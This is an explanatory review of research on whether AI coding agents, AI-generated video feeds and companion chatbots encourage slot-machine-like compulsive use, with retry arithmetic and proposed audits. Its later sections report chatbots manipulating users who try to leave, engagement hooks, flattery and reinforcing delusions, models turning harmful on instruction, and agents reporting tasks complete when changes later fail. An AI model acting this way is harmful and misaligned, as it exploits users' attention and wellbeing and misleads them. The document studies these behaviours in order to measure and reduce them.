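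Overall, these studies suggest that coding agents typically help, but by less than they seem to. A disguised loss on a slot machine, by contrast, leaves the player worse off than not betting. A coding agent can still leave an individual project worse off, and the harm may appear late. Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding in Software Development*, reviewed 266 sources and found that most of the comparable ones reported short-term productivity gains and long-term maintenance problems. They rated the evidence for both as weak.

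The delay can harm one person even if the average result is good. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Newport quotes a senior engineer who at first thought Claude Code had cut a week's work to two days. Features he built with it later crashed his company's product twice, and his boss threatened to fire him. He now writes most of his code by hand. His early enthusiasm fits Thomas's account of misleading feedback, but he was able to cut back once he learned of the problems, so his use doesn't look compulsive.

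### Repeated prompts and real control

In *Building Software by Rolling the Dice*, Chou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied 20 YouTube videos about vibe coding, including seven that showed people at work. Those seven together lasted about 16 hours and contained 254 prompts, or roughly 16 an hour. The title refers to coders who compared fixing bugs with AI to throwing dice.

The researchers counted a prompt as rolling the dice if it repeated an earlier request without adding anything new, for example by pasting in the same error message. Two of the seven coders did this in nearly 40% of their prompts. Over about an hour, one of them sent 31 prompts in a row that contained only error messages, hoping the agent would eventually fix the problem.

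The other five, who read the code or had relevant experience, typically repeated themselves in fewer than 20% of their prompts. Some of them used Cursor, as did one of the two who repeated themselves most, so the product alone can't explain the slot-machine style of play. The person who sent the 31 error messages said they envied senior developers who would know what the messages meant, so having no alternative may have mattered more than the thrill of another try.

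Long waits also make the loop unlike a slot machine's. In each of the five unedited sessions, coders spent more than 20% of their time waiting for the agent, and in one session more than half. One prompt took 27 minutes. The waits frustrated people but didn't necessarily make them stop. Some sent several prompts in parallel, and one admitted to habitually scrolling through videos between prompts, which is a much faster loop than prompting the agent.

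Seven people performing for an audience are a poor guide to programmers in general. One said he would accept all the agent's changes without reading them because that was the spirit of vibe coding. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 experienced developers and saw very different behaviour. Nine, all working in areas they knew well, carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three with unfamiliar tasks let the agent lead and didn't always read the code, but they monitored its decisions and checked what the program did. The last wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain the existing software.

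The same researchers surveyed 99 experienced developers, who said they modified the agents' code about half the time. They rated their enjoyment of working with agents, compared with working without them, at 5.1 out of 6. The respondents were active in AI-related projects and probably liked the tools already. The 13 observed developers may also have been more careful than they would be alone late at night, because each spent 45 minutes explaining their work to researchers on a video call.

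Still, these programmers had some control, unlike a slot player, because they could read the code, reject a change or give the agent a missing fact. Thomas could be right that people overestimate their influence, since one coder in the videos tried apologising to the agent for being angry, but they would be overestimating control they do have.

### When another attempt is worth making

A run of failures also means something different to a programmer than it does to a slot player. Suppose that each attempt takes *c* minutes, including the time to check the result, and succeeds with probability *p*. On average it takes 1/*p* attempts to succeed, so:

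Expected time = *c* ÷ *p*

If each attempt takes ten minutes and works 25% of the time, the agent needs 40 minutes on average. A programmer who could write the code in 30 minutes would do better to write it by hand. The agent may still be tempting, because the programmer compares ten minutes for the next prompt with 30 minutes of work.

The programmer can also try once and then give up. An extra attempt costs *c* minutes and has a chance *p* of saving the time that the work would take by hand, so it is worthwhile only if:

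*p* × time by hand > *c*

In the example, 25% of 30 minutes is 7.5 minutes, which is less than the ten minutes an attempt takes, so even one try loses time on average.

Usually the programmer doesn't know *p*. Suppose that half of all tasks are suitable for the agent, and that it succeeds on 50% of attempts at suitable tasks and 10% of attempts at unsuitable ones. Three failures in a row happen 12.5% of the time on a suitable task (0.5³) and 72.9% of the time on an unsuitable one (0.9³). After three failures, the chance that the task is suitable therefore drops from 50% to 0.125 ÷ (0.125 + 0.729), or about 15%.

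| Failures so far | Chance that the task suits the agent | Chance that the next attempt works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 36% | 24% |
| 2 | 24% | 19% |
| 3 | 15% | 16% |
| 4 | 9% | 13% |

If the job would take an hour by hand, a ten-minute attempt with the agent is worthwhile if its chance of success is above one in six. The best plan is to try up to three times and do the work by hand if every attempt fails, which takes 48 minutes on average. Prompting until the agent succeeds takes 60 minutes on average, the same as writing the code by hand from the start, so the agent saves time in this example only if the user knows when to give up on it.

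A programmer who thinks a fix is due after ten identical prompts have failed is making a worse mistake than a gambler who thinks a win is due after ten losses. The odds on a slot machine are the same on every spin, so the gambler's losses don't lower the chance of winning, but each failed prompt is a reason to expect another failure.

Under these assumptions, after 31 failures in a row, the chance that the task suited the agent would be about one in 80 million. The real case was less clear-cut, because a new error message can mean that the agent has fixed one fault and reached the next, and a prompt that adds a useful fact can raise *p*. Someone who can't program also can't compare the agent's time with the time they would take by hand. They may otherwise have to hire a developer or abandon the project, so it can be reasonable for them to persist for much longer.

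Programmers would probably find this rule easiest to follow if they chose a limit before starting. After each failure, one more attempt seems like a small commitment, and when an agent succeeds unpredictably, programmers who ignore the limit will sometimes be rewarded with a success.

### Longer tasks and more agents

Quentin Rousseau, a technology executive, says that coding agents "operate like slot machines", because a prompt usually gets some coding done but sometimes fails badly. He told Axios (*AI agents are scrambling power users' brains*, 2026) that he couldn't sleep for months after he started using them, and eventually needed medication. However, a single agent that attempts twelve tasks an hour, each with an even chance of success, produces only six units of surprise an hour by the earlier measure, compared with about 260 for a fast slot machine. The measure doesn't account for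 how much each outcome matters, and fixing a bug may matter far more to someone than winning a spin.

As agents become able to work alone for longer, each one returns results less often. But a user can make up for that by running more of them. These are the numbers of results per hour:

| Length of task | 1 agent | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 12 | 120 | 1,200 |
| 1 hour | 1 | 10 | 100 |
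| 8 hours | 0.1 | 1.3 | 12.5 |

A programmer with one agent on an eight-hour task can go home and look at the result in the morning. With 100 such agents, results arrive as often as they would from one agent doing five-minute tasks. They also arrive at irregular times, which could encourage people to keep checking, as they do with email.

Some developers do work on this scale. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes Peter Steinberger, the friend who got Ronacher hooked, who wrote about running around 100 agents at once on a single project. In May 2026, three developers with about 100 agents ran up a bill of $1.3 million in 30 days, or about $1,800 an hour, and defended it as the deliberate cost of heavy automation.

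But Steinberger neither read the code nor followed individual tasks, so he never saw most of the results. His role was more like managing a factory than playing 100 slot machines. Working this way is also unusual. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites a May 2026 Stack Overflow article whose title describes agentic AI at work as "Mostly Single-Agent and Monitored".

People who run many agents seem to get less scrutiny from colleagues. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations on GitHub. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, but less than 30% of pull requests from people running fleets of agents. Part of that gap predates the agents, because the rate for fleet operators was already only about 50% in early 2024.

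Less review makes it easier to mistake activity for progress. Ronacher describes watching someone run a tenth parallel session at 3 a.m. and claim never to have been more productive. He thought the person might need a break, and wondered how often he was like that himself.

### Compulsion and pressure at work

Someone may code until 3 a.m. because they can't stop, because they have a deadline, or because they enjoy it. Surveys often don't separate these reasons. Coddy, a company that teaches programming, classified 41% of developers in its 2026 survey as "Hooked" because they reported at least three of four signs of compulsive use, such as losing track of time and promising themselves just one more iteration.

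Losing track of time is also typical of enjoyable, harmless work, so the 41% probably includes many people who were just absorbed. In the same survey, 80% of developers said their AI use had felt more like dependence than an advantage, but this could include people who felt that way only once. The heaviest users were 51% more likely to report burnout but also 74% more likely to get a raise or promotion. Both results could occur without any compulsion if the heaviest users tend to be ambitious people who work long hours.

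For a University of California, Berkeley, study, Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye spent eight months at an American technology firm with about 200 employees. They observed staff two days a week and conducted about 40 interviews, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*. Employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked for more hours of the day. Counts, writing for the university, says they often did so "without being asked to".

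These employees worked longer without being ordered to, but they may still have felt pressure. People may fear falling behind colleagues who use AI, or losing their jobs to it. Some companies apply pressure openly. Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools, according to He and colleagues. The Next Web reports that Amazon employees used agents excessively to climb an internal leaderboard of AI use, which the company has since shut down. Their wasteful use was a response to an incentive, and shutting down the leaderboard removed that incentive.

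At the company that set out to double its output, average working time rose modestly. Developers were active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. AI use was unlimited and management encouraged it, so a widespread loss of control should have caused a larger rise. But a few developers could still have been working through the night without changing the average much.

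The clearest accounts of lost control come from people who set their own hours. In LeadDev's *‘Addictive’ agentic coding has developers losing sleep* (2026), the software founder Bhavin Sheth describes sitting down to finish one more thing, still being there in the early hours, and being too tired to concentrate the next day. Another founder, Naz Avo, skipped sleep because he hadn't used up his daily allowance, and felt guilty when he closed his laptop. Sheth's case comes close to compulsive use as defined here, because he kept going after he had meant to stop and suffered for it. But founders also have money and reputation at stake, which could also explain the long hours, and a few people who chose to talk to a journalist can't show how common the problem is.

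These accounts point to missing stopping cues more than to speed. Sheth says he used to stop when he got stuck. Rebecca Koniahgari, a technical lead, told LeadDev that AI removes several stopping points, including the wait for a colleague's review, because every problem now has an immediate next step. An agent that took five minutes longer over each task would still offer a next step. If this explanation is right, slowing agents down would help less than giving people a good place to stop.

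The same could apply to agents that do other office work. The Berkeley study included product, design and operations staff as well as engineers, and Avo was using agents for marketing and content as well as code. Such work often has no equivalent of a software test, which can show a programmer within minutes that an attempt has failed. A marketing plan can look finished for months before anyone knows whether it worked. The retry rule is hard to apply here because the user can't count the failures.

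## Feeds of AI-generated images and video

A feed of AI-generated video gives much faster feedback than most tasks people give to AI agents. Apps with these feeds usually let people make clips as well as watch them, and making clips resembles gambling in different ways than watching them does.

### Watching and making

Users watch these feeds in a familiar loop, swiping from clip to clip. Making images or video is a second loop, in which the user writes a prompt, sees how close the result comes to what they imagined, and often tries again.

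| Gambling feature | Watching | Making |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | A few seconds | Time, effort and sometimes credits |
| Wait for the outcome | About a second | As long as the model takes to generate the clip |
| Unpredictable reward | Whether the next clip appeals | Whether the result matches the idea |
| Near-miss | No clear equivalent | A clip that is right except for one flaw |
| Stopping point | None, unless the app adds one | A good enough clip, or no more credits |

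Watching a feed of AI-generated images or video is like playing a slot machine in its pace and lack of an endpoint, but the viewer stakes no money. Generating the images or video can cost money, but near-misses are more useful than on a slot machine because a user who sees what went wrong can change the prompt. If they run the same prompt again, the next result depends largely on luck.

Even then, making differs from slot play, because the user keeps the best result so far and each further attempt is worth less. Suppose that the quality of a clip is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of *n* attempts then has an average quality of *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 0.50 after one attempt, 0.75 after three and 0.91 after ten. If the best clip so far has quality *b*, one more attempt improves on it by an average of:

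Expected improvement = (1 − *b*)² ÷ 2

If the time and credits for an attempt are worth 0.02 on the same scale, another attempt is worthwhile only while *b* is below 0.8. Reaching that level takes five attempts on average. A user who already has a clip of quality 0.9 and continues gains an average of 0.005 per attempt, a quarter of the value of the time and credits used. But one attempt in ten will still produce a better clip, and these occasional successes could keep someone generating long after it has stopped being worthwhile.

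### What the apps do now

OpenAI's Sora app, released in September 2025, offered both loops. Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) describes it as an attempt to win some of the attention, and perhaps the advertising money, that short videos attract. OpenAI closed the app and website on 26 April 2026 and set 24 September as the end date for the version that other developers could build on, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. People who had bought credits could still spend them on Codex.

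Meta launched a similar feed, Vibes, inside its Meta AI app. *Meta Tests Standalone 'Vibes' App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (eWeek, 2026) reports that Meta was testing Vibes as a separate app by February 2026. The test started in Brazil and Mexico, according to Social Media Today. A Meta help page now covers Vibes apps and websites, which are not available everywhere. Users can regenerate a video in a new style or apply another person's edits to their own, and an edited video can last up to ten seconds.

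Meta has also extended the loop of prompting and generating beyond video. Its Pocket app lets people generate small interactive "gizmos" from text prompts (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches Pocket creative app*). *Meta's Pocket app is now live across the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the app became available nationwide in August. Meta had hired the team behind it in March, and the team's original app, Gizmo, closed on the day of the nationwide release.

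### What generation could add to a feed

In both Vibes and Sora, users generated clips by writing prompts, and other users scrolled through them. An app could also generate clips automatically for each viewer, but descriptions of the two apps don't include such a feature. Most of the ways generation might make a feed more compelling are therefore still hypothetical.

One difference from ordinary feeds is that AI-generated feeds can have an unlimited supply. Ordinary video apps already hold far more clips than anyone could watch, so this matters mainly for narrow tastes. If an app has only 500 clips of the kind someone likes, they will run out in less than an hour and a half at one clip every ten seconds. A generator could keep producing more, so the viewer would lose the unintended stopping cue of running out of clips.

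Companies could also generate each clip for a single viewer, but the obstacle is cost. Suppose a ten-second clip costs five cents to generate. An hour of viewing would then cost the company $18 per person if each clip had one viewer, but less than a fifth of a cent if 10,000 people watched each clip. Even with shared clips, Sora used a lot of computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Clips made for one viewer could become affordable if generation becomes much cheaper.

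A generator could also change the content according to how long someone watches. Recommendation systems can already choose among existing clips in this way, which seems to increase the time people spend on the platforms. Raw Story's *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* describes Meta-backed research in which people spent less time on social media platforms without algorithm-based feeds. A generator could alter the colours, the voice or the ending and test which version kept the viewer watching, without waiting for someone to upload a suitable clip.

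This may or may not make the rewards more like those of a slot machine. As with recommendations, a generator that pleased the viewer nearly every time would make the feed less surprising. But if the company trained it to increase watching time, and viewers stayed longer when good clips were rare and irregular, it could learn to produce that pattern without anyone designing it.

### Experiments with autoplay and pauses

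No published study appears to have measured compulsive use of a feed of AI-generated images or video. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) analyses users' comments on Sora to study how they judged the videos, but it doesn't examine whether they struggled to stop watching. The closest evidence comes from experiments that changed how easily people could start or continue using other video and social media apps.

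Netflix normally starts the next episode after five seconds. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) reports a trial in which a random half of 76 regular US viewers turned autoplay off for 10 to 17 days. They watched 21 minutes less a day than the other half, and their sessions were 17.6 minutes shorter. Before the trial, participants watched about 50 minutes a day, in sessions averaging 56 minutes.

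Both groups watched more per day than they had before the trial, so the daily figure reflects a smaller increase in the group without autoplay. Sessions in that group did become shorter than before. The estimates are also rough, because the researchers judged how unusual the changes were by comparing them with 164 earlier periods that overlapped so much that six months contained only about 16 separate ones.

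Turning autoplay off lengthened the gap between videos by only 24 seconds on average, so the extra waiting can't account for much of the difference. Having to choose the next episode may have mattered more. One participant realised they were on the third episode because they had had to press the button three times. But people scrolling through short clips already have to swipe for each one, so requiring an action may not be enough to make them stop and think.

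Ruiz, Molina León and Heuer (2024), in *Design Frictions on Social Media*, tested a more demanding action by requiring 30 participants to react to each post before they could see more. Participants remembered the posts better than with an endless scroll, but most found the design frustrating. Their frustration resembles gamblers' dislike of slower machines and suggests that, given a choice, people would abandon an app that interrupted every event.

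An app could instead interrupt people once, after they have scrolled for a while. Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026), in *Can't Stop*, followed 104 users of TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube Shorts for a week. After 15 minutes of continuous scrolling, each user randomly got a pop-up suggesting a break, vibrations that grew stronger, or dark spots that gradually covered the screen. The median time to stop was 7 seconds after the pop-up, 28 seconds after the vibrations began and 56 after the spots did. People with low self-control stopped sooner with the pop-up than with the vibrations.

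These times probably make all three designs look more effective than they are. Every long session included an interruption, so the experiment can't show how many people would have stopped anyway. Participants also earned about 50p for each questionnaire they completed, and the questionnaire appeared only when they stopped scrolling. In 13.7% of cases, they started another session of at least 15 minutes within five minutes of stopping. Meinhardt and colleagues acknowledge that some may have done so to earn another payment.

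Pauses before an app opens have had larger effects. In an experiment by the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority, *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025), 269 teenagers used their phones normally for two weeks, then had one of three interventions for the next four. According to *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence*, a paper on the same experiment, a short wait reduced daily social media use by 38.0%, and having to plan their use reduced it by 33.8%. A prompt to reflect made no significant difference. The Authority reports slightly smaller reductions, of 31–36%.

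The participants had averaged 3 hours and 19 minutes a day, so a 38% cut would save about 75 minutes. They had about 106 interactions each per day, and even if every one had triggered the six-second wait, the waits would have totaled less than 11 minutes. Most of the reduction must therefore have come from people deciding not to open the app, or trying to open it less often.

Every group received an intervention, so the reductions are relative to the first two weeks. If teenagers had cut down only because they knew researchers were watching, those who got the reflection prompt should have cut down too. People who got the pause had fewer but longer sessions, so it did not help them stop once they were in the app. A pause at the start may do little for someone who opens a feed once at 11 p.m. and is still there at 2 a.m.

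Purohit and colleagues cut Facebook's newsfeed to a minimum in a field experiment with 138 users. Time on the site fell by 64%, or by 39% when users could then manage the feed themselves. Some users became more aware of their habits, while others feared missing out. In *A Controlled Study of Interventions for Self-Control on Facebook*, 58 students had either no newsfeed, reminders of their goals or just a white background for two weeks. Removing the newsfeed and showing reminders both helped students stay on task, so it isn't always necessary to take the feed away.

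There is less evidence on whether such effects last. Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024), in *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse*, analysed data from 1,039 people who used one sec, an app that makes them wait before opening other apps. Their attempts to open those apps became less frequent over an average of 13.4 weeks. Use seemed to rise again when they took breaks from one sec, then fell once they resumed. The pause therefore seems to work while it is in place, without permanently changing the habit. Haliburton and colleagues recruited participants through a banner inside one sec, so the sample would have included only people who had chosen to install the app and had not already given up on it.

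A fall in use doesn't show that the use people gave up was compulsive. In the Netflix trial, 95% of participants said beforehand that they felt in control of how long they watched, and about half of those who had turned autoplay off planned to turn it back on. The Hamilton Project, an American economic policy group, describes an experiment in which researchers tried to measure unwanted use directly. They attributed 31% of participants' social media use, or 48 minutes a day, to self-control problems made worse by habit. The amount varied greatly between people.

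### Whether viewers get bored

AI-generated clips might be too dull for anyone to watch compulsively. In *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, Dorn (2025) asks whether TikTok's model can work when almost everyone involved is a bot. Sora's downloads peaked at about 3.3 million in November 2025 (iAfrica), and by January the app had dropped out of the 100 most popular iPhone apps in the US (Neowin, *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs*).

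Downloads count new users, though, so they are weak evidence of how long existing users stayed. OpenAI closed the app to save computing power and narrow its focus, so the closure doesn't prove that viewers were bored either. Some clearly weren't, since people commenting on Sora called videos "brilliantly executed" and discussed whether objects moved realistically. That interest might fade once realistic AI video becomes ordinary. Meta cited "strong early traction" when it began testing the separate Vibes app, but it has an incentive to say so.

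Boredom may not stop people from swiping either. Researchers at the University of Toronto Scarborough ran experiments with around 1,200 people in the US and Canada, according to The Star's *Study* (2024). Tubefilter's *Research shows that the cure for boredom is to watch* (2024) quotes their finding that switching between videos, or skipping within one, increased boredom and reduced satisfaction. If bored people respond by swiping sooner, they could become more bored and swipe even faster.

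A dull feed could therefore have a higher event frequency than a good one. Suppose that a viewer watches an appealing clip for ten seconds and swipes past a dull one after two. The last column uses the earlier measure of surprise:

| Clips that appeal | Clips an hour | Appealing clips an hour | Surprise an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 391 | 352 | 70 |
| 50% | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| 10% | 1,286 | 129 | 231 |

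The worst feed is the most like a slot machine. Viewers enjoy one in ten of its clips, which matches the win rate of the 10% machine described earlier. The clips also come nearly as fast as the machine's spins and produce almost as much surprise. But most people would probably leave this feed sooner than the best one, where they enjoy nearly three times as many clips. If so, surprise per hour is a poor guide to how long people watch. The theory of unpredictable rewards would be more useful for explaining why someone keeps swiping through a feed they no longer enjoy.

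## How to test an AI product for compulsive use

Companies can easily count messages, clips or tasks, but these counts partly measure how fast the product is. In the last example, viewers of the dullest feed swiped more than three times as often as viewers of the best one, so judging the feeds by swipes would make the dull one look harder to leave.

Faster replies increase the number of exchanges even when users don't stay longer. Suppose a user takes 20 seconds to read each reply and write the next message, and the AI companion takes 10 seconds to answer. The user gets through 120 exchanges an hour. If the company cuts the wait to one second, the same user gets through 171.

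Measuring time spent avoids this problem, but people also spend a lot of time on useful products. Time spent can fall when a product improves, because a better answer may end the conversation sooner.

How people use AI may matter more than how often they use it. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) surveyed 114 of the 149 people from Chandra and colleagues' five-week experiment a year later. Scores for problematic use correlated at 0.44 with how often people used AI and at 0.69 with how much they used it for emotional purposes, such as managing their feelings. Part of the second correlation comes from overlap between the measures, because the questionnaire on problematic use also covers turning to AI to relieve anxiety.

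### Five better outcomes

A test for compulsive use should record what people intended and what their use cost them.

| Outcome | Definition | Source of data |
|---|---|---|
| Overrun | Minutes of use beyond what the person planned before starting | A question at the start, then the app's log |
| Failed attempt to stop | Returning within, say, ten minutes of deciding to stop for the day | A "done for today" button, then the log |
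| Later regret | Wishing the next day that they had used it less | One question the next day |
| Displaced sleep or contact | Going to bed later than intended, or skipping time with someone, because of the product | A short daily diary |
| Overspending | Money spent beyond a limit the person set in advance | Payment records |

Each of these outcomes can have an innocent explanation. Someone with a free evening may plan 20 minutes, stay for an hour and be glad they did. The evidence of compulsive use is stronger when several outcomes occur together. For example, a programmer who meant to stop at 11 p.m. may work until 2 a.m. and regret it the next day. For spending, the test should use the user's original limit, because people can raise a limit during a session.

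Asking people about their plans can also change their behaviour. Danish teenagers spent about a third less time on social media when they had to plan their use, so a trial should ask every group the same question.

Daily questions rely less on memory than the British gambling surveys, which ask people to recall the past 12 months. Solly and colleagues recommend ecological momentary assessment, in which people answer brief questions repeatedly during their ordinary lives. They also describe two newer questionnaires that measure time lost, loss of control and urges for a particular behaviour. These measures are closer to compulsive use than a general addiction score is.

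### What chatbot addiction questionnaires measure

Researchers have mostly used addiction questionnaires instead of such outcomes. Vasiliu counts at least seven in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026). One of the best known is the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which Yu and colleagues based on the proposed criteria for internet gaming disorder and tested on 1,040 Taiwanese adults. OpenAI and MIT used it to measure one of the four outcomes in their trial, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

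Other questionnaires are closer copies of earlier addiction scales. *Initial Psychometric Evaluation of the Problematic Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Scale* describes one for Chinese school students. Its developers took a ten-item smartphone addiction scale and replaced the references to smartphones with references to generative AI. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* and found scales adapted from ones for social media, mobile apps and computers. One study included seven items from a scale for fast food addiction.

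According to James and Tunney, researchers usually start with anecdotes about a behaviour, adapt the criteria for gambling or drug addiction into a questionnaire, and then look for correlations with traits such as impulsivity.

Vasiliu warns that copying items risks circular reasoning. If the items come from the criteria for addiction, high scores will look like addiction whether or not chatbot use works the same way. Copying isn't necessarily a mistake, though, because losing control of a chatbot may well feel like losing control of a phone.

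The usual statistical checks can't establish that a questionnaire measures compulsive use. Researchers typically test whether people who agree with one item also tend to agree with the others. A six-item scale passed this test with 677 people in *Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative artificial intelligence use*, but enthusiasm for AI could produce the same pattern. Scores on the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale correlate with depression and distress, which shows that the scale captures more than heavy use. The correlation doesn't show whether the chatbot causes the distress or people use it for relief.

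A stronger check would compare questionnaire scores with clinicians' assessments. Researchers developing the South Oaks Gambling Screen could recruit hundreds of people who already had a diagnosis, but chatbot addiction has no agreed diagnosis to test a questionnaire against. Researchers could still have interviewers who don't know the scores talk to high and low scorers, then check whether the high scorers had more often lost control of their use and been harmed by it.

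Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, object that these scales can classify intensive or habitual use as an illness, and warn of unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation. Some items support this objection. Dagnino and colleagues found a scale that combined "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" with "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information" in a single score. Someone could agree with the second statement because ChatGPT is good at finding information.

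The 11 items in the four-week ChatGPT trial, which *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) lists in full, show what an average can hide. People rate each item from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). Suppose that one user gives a 5 to each of these four items and a 1 to the rest:

- having thoughts of the chatbot linger in their mind
- opening it without having intended to
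- spending progressively more time on it
- turning to it when they feel helpless or anxious

Another user gives a 5 to four different items: failing to cut down, putting off necessary tasks, continuing despite problems, and losing sleep. Both users average 2.45, below the midpoint of 3, but the first could be an enthusiastic new user, while the second probably needs help.

Suh and colleagues' version of the scale is even less suited to detecting compulsive use. They dropped the item about failing to cut down, because another questionnaire in their survey measured something similar, and added one about becoming "fully absorbed". Only seven of their 114 participants scored above the midpoint. Vasiliu cites studies in which 17% of Chinese adolescents were classed as dependent on AI, rising to 24% a semester later, and 33% of a group of Zimbabwean undergraduates showed addictive patterns. The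 studies used different questionnaires and cut-offs, so the figures don't show that the problem is more common in one country than another.

These questionnaires would be more useful if researchers separately reported the items on failed attempts to cut back, lost sleep and continued use despite problems. They could then check the answers against logs and diaries.

### Auditing the product's features

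An easier first test is to examine the product itself for the features that might make gambling harmful. An auditor can measure event rate with a stopwatch by timing the wait for each outcome and the gap before the next action.

To measure the variability of the reward, users could rate a random sample of replies, clips or completed tasks as satisfying or not. If a share *p* satisfies a user, then by the earlier measure:

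Average surprise per event = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

The auditor has to calculate the share of clips liked separately for each user. If half the users like every clip and the other half like none, the overall share is 50%, even though no user faces any uncertainty about whether they will like the next clip.

The accuracy of success signals is the share of apparent successes that left the user better off. Suppose a coding agent reports 100 tasks as complete, and a month later 70 of the changes still work and were worth making. Its accuracy is 70%, compared with 40% for the celebrations in the 20-line slot game.

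To check for stopping cues, the auditor can list every point where the product pauses or stops and record what it shows the user there, such as a spending total or an invitation to buy more credits.

Asking users which features keep them using a product is a useful supplement. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) asked young adults how each of 15 design features affected their chatbot use, from "significantly decreases" to "significantly increases". Users may be poor judges of speed, though, as most of the Sydney gamblers were. An audit of features can only show that a product resembles a slot machine, since a dull product could have all of these features without anyone using it compulsively.

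### Testing how models reply

Automated tests are better suited to chatbots, whose replies can encourage people to stay. The simplest test is to say goodbye and check the reply for manipulation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) used a language model to play the user on six companion apps. After four replies from the companion, the simulated user said something like "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 1,200 responses to these farewells and sorted the manipulative ones into six types, such as implying that the user was leaving too soon or carrying on as if the user hadn't said goodbye.

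Other tests cover a wider range of behaviour. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 969 opening messages. Real ChatGPT users wrote a third of these, and the rest were rewritten from such messages. Another model judged whether each reply broke any of nine rules. One rule bans "engagement hooks", meaning tactics that prolong the conversation, encourage return visits or foster emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for.

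Of the models released in September 2026, Grok-4.7 broke the rules in 13.8% of checks, GPT-6 Astra in 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 28.6%. The open-weight models, DeepSeek and Qwen, remained at around 60%. These rates are probably much higher than in everyday conversation, because the researchers chose checks that at least one of three older models had failed. The overall rates are also a poor measure of engagement hooks in particular, because the most common failures were not disclosing that the user was talking to an AI, offering the chatbot as a substitute for people, and flattery.

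In a separate set of 229 longer conversations, Grok-4.7's rate rose to 20.1% and GPT-6 Astra's to 24.0%, partly because each check covered several replies. The benchmark leaves out notifications and support for time limits, which are features of the app rather than of a single reply.

A company that builds an app on one of these models can also change how the model behaves. HumaneBench is a test of 15 models under three conditions, with 800 scenarios that cover, among other things, respect for the user's attention. According to dig.watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being*, two-thirds of the models became harmful when instructed to disregard the user's well-being.

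Auditors should test the finished product as well as the model. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, either in ChatGPT's chat window or through the API, the connection that software developers use. GPT-4o's negative behaviour, such as flattering users and reinforcing their delusions, was nearly twice as intense through the API. GPT-5's was more intense in the chat window, but by a smaller margin. When the researchers repeated a test through the same API two months later, they got the opposite result, so one audit isn't enough for a product that its maker keeps updating.

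### Inferring a companion's habits from real conversations

Scripted tests may miss what happens when people talk to a chatbot for weeks. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 47,000 turns of real conversations with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. A language model sorted the users' messages into five categories, including distress, requests for help and statements of belief. It sorted the chatbots' replies into seven, such as advice, a follow-up question, or pushback and referral to outside help.

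The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that best explain a behaviour, to find each chatbot's response policy, meaning the probability of each kind of reply to each kind of message. When users expressed inner distress, GPT-4.1 was 30 percentage points more likely than Replika to offer practical advice. Replika was 22 points more likely than Character.AI to ask a follow-up question, though this difference was less certain. Over four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer questions.

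Chu and colleagues regard follow-up questions as helpful friction because they can prompt users to examine what they have said. But Chen and Hiniker's participants found that these questions can also keep a conversation going. An audit for compulsive use would therefore need to categorize messages that signal an ending separately, to identify the questions that discourage people from leaving.

The comparison between products is also rough. Character.AI and Replika users chose which conversations to donate, whereas the GPT-4.1 conversations came from a controlled study. The Replika results come from only 47 conversations, a few of them extremely long. The method shows how the chatbots behaved, but not what their makers trained them to do.

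None of these audits shows whether the replies change what people do. *AI Watchdog* (2026) comes closer by inserting manipulative messages at set points in live conversations and recording whether participants accept the chatbot's suggestion. Researchers could adapt this design by having the chatbot reply at random with either a hook or a plain goodbye when someone tries to leave.

### A trial of speed, variability and stopping cues

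Only an experiment that varies these features separately can show whether an AI product affects people the way a slot machine might. The completed companion trials did not vary them separately, and many of the gambling experiments were too small or too short.

Suppose that a company randomly assigns existing users of an AI companion to one of eight versions, which combine three features:

| Feature | Version A | Version B |
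|---|---|---|
| Reply delay | Immediate | Ten seconds |
| Quality of replies | Variable | Steady |
| At the planned finishing time | Nothing happens | The app shows the time and wraps up the conversation |

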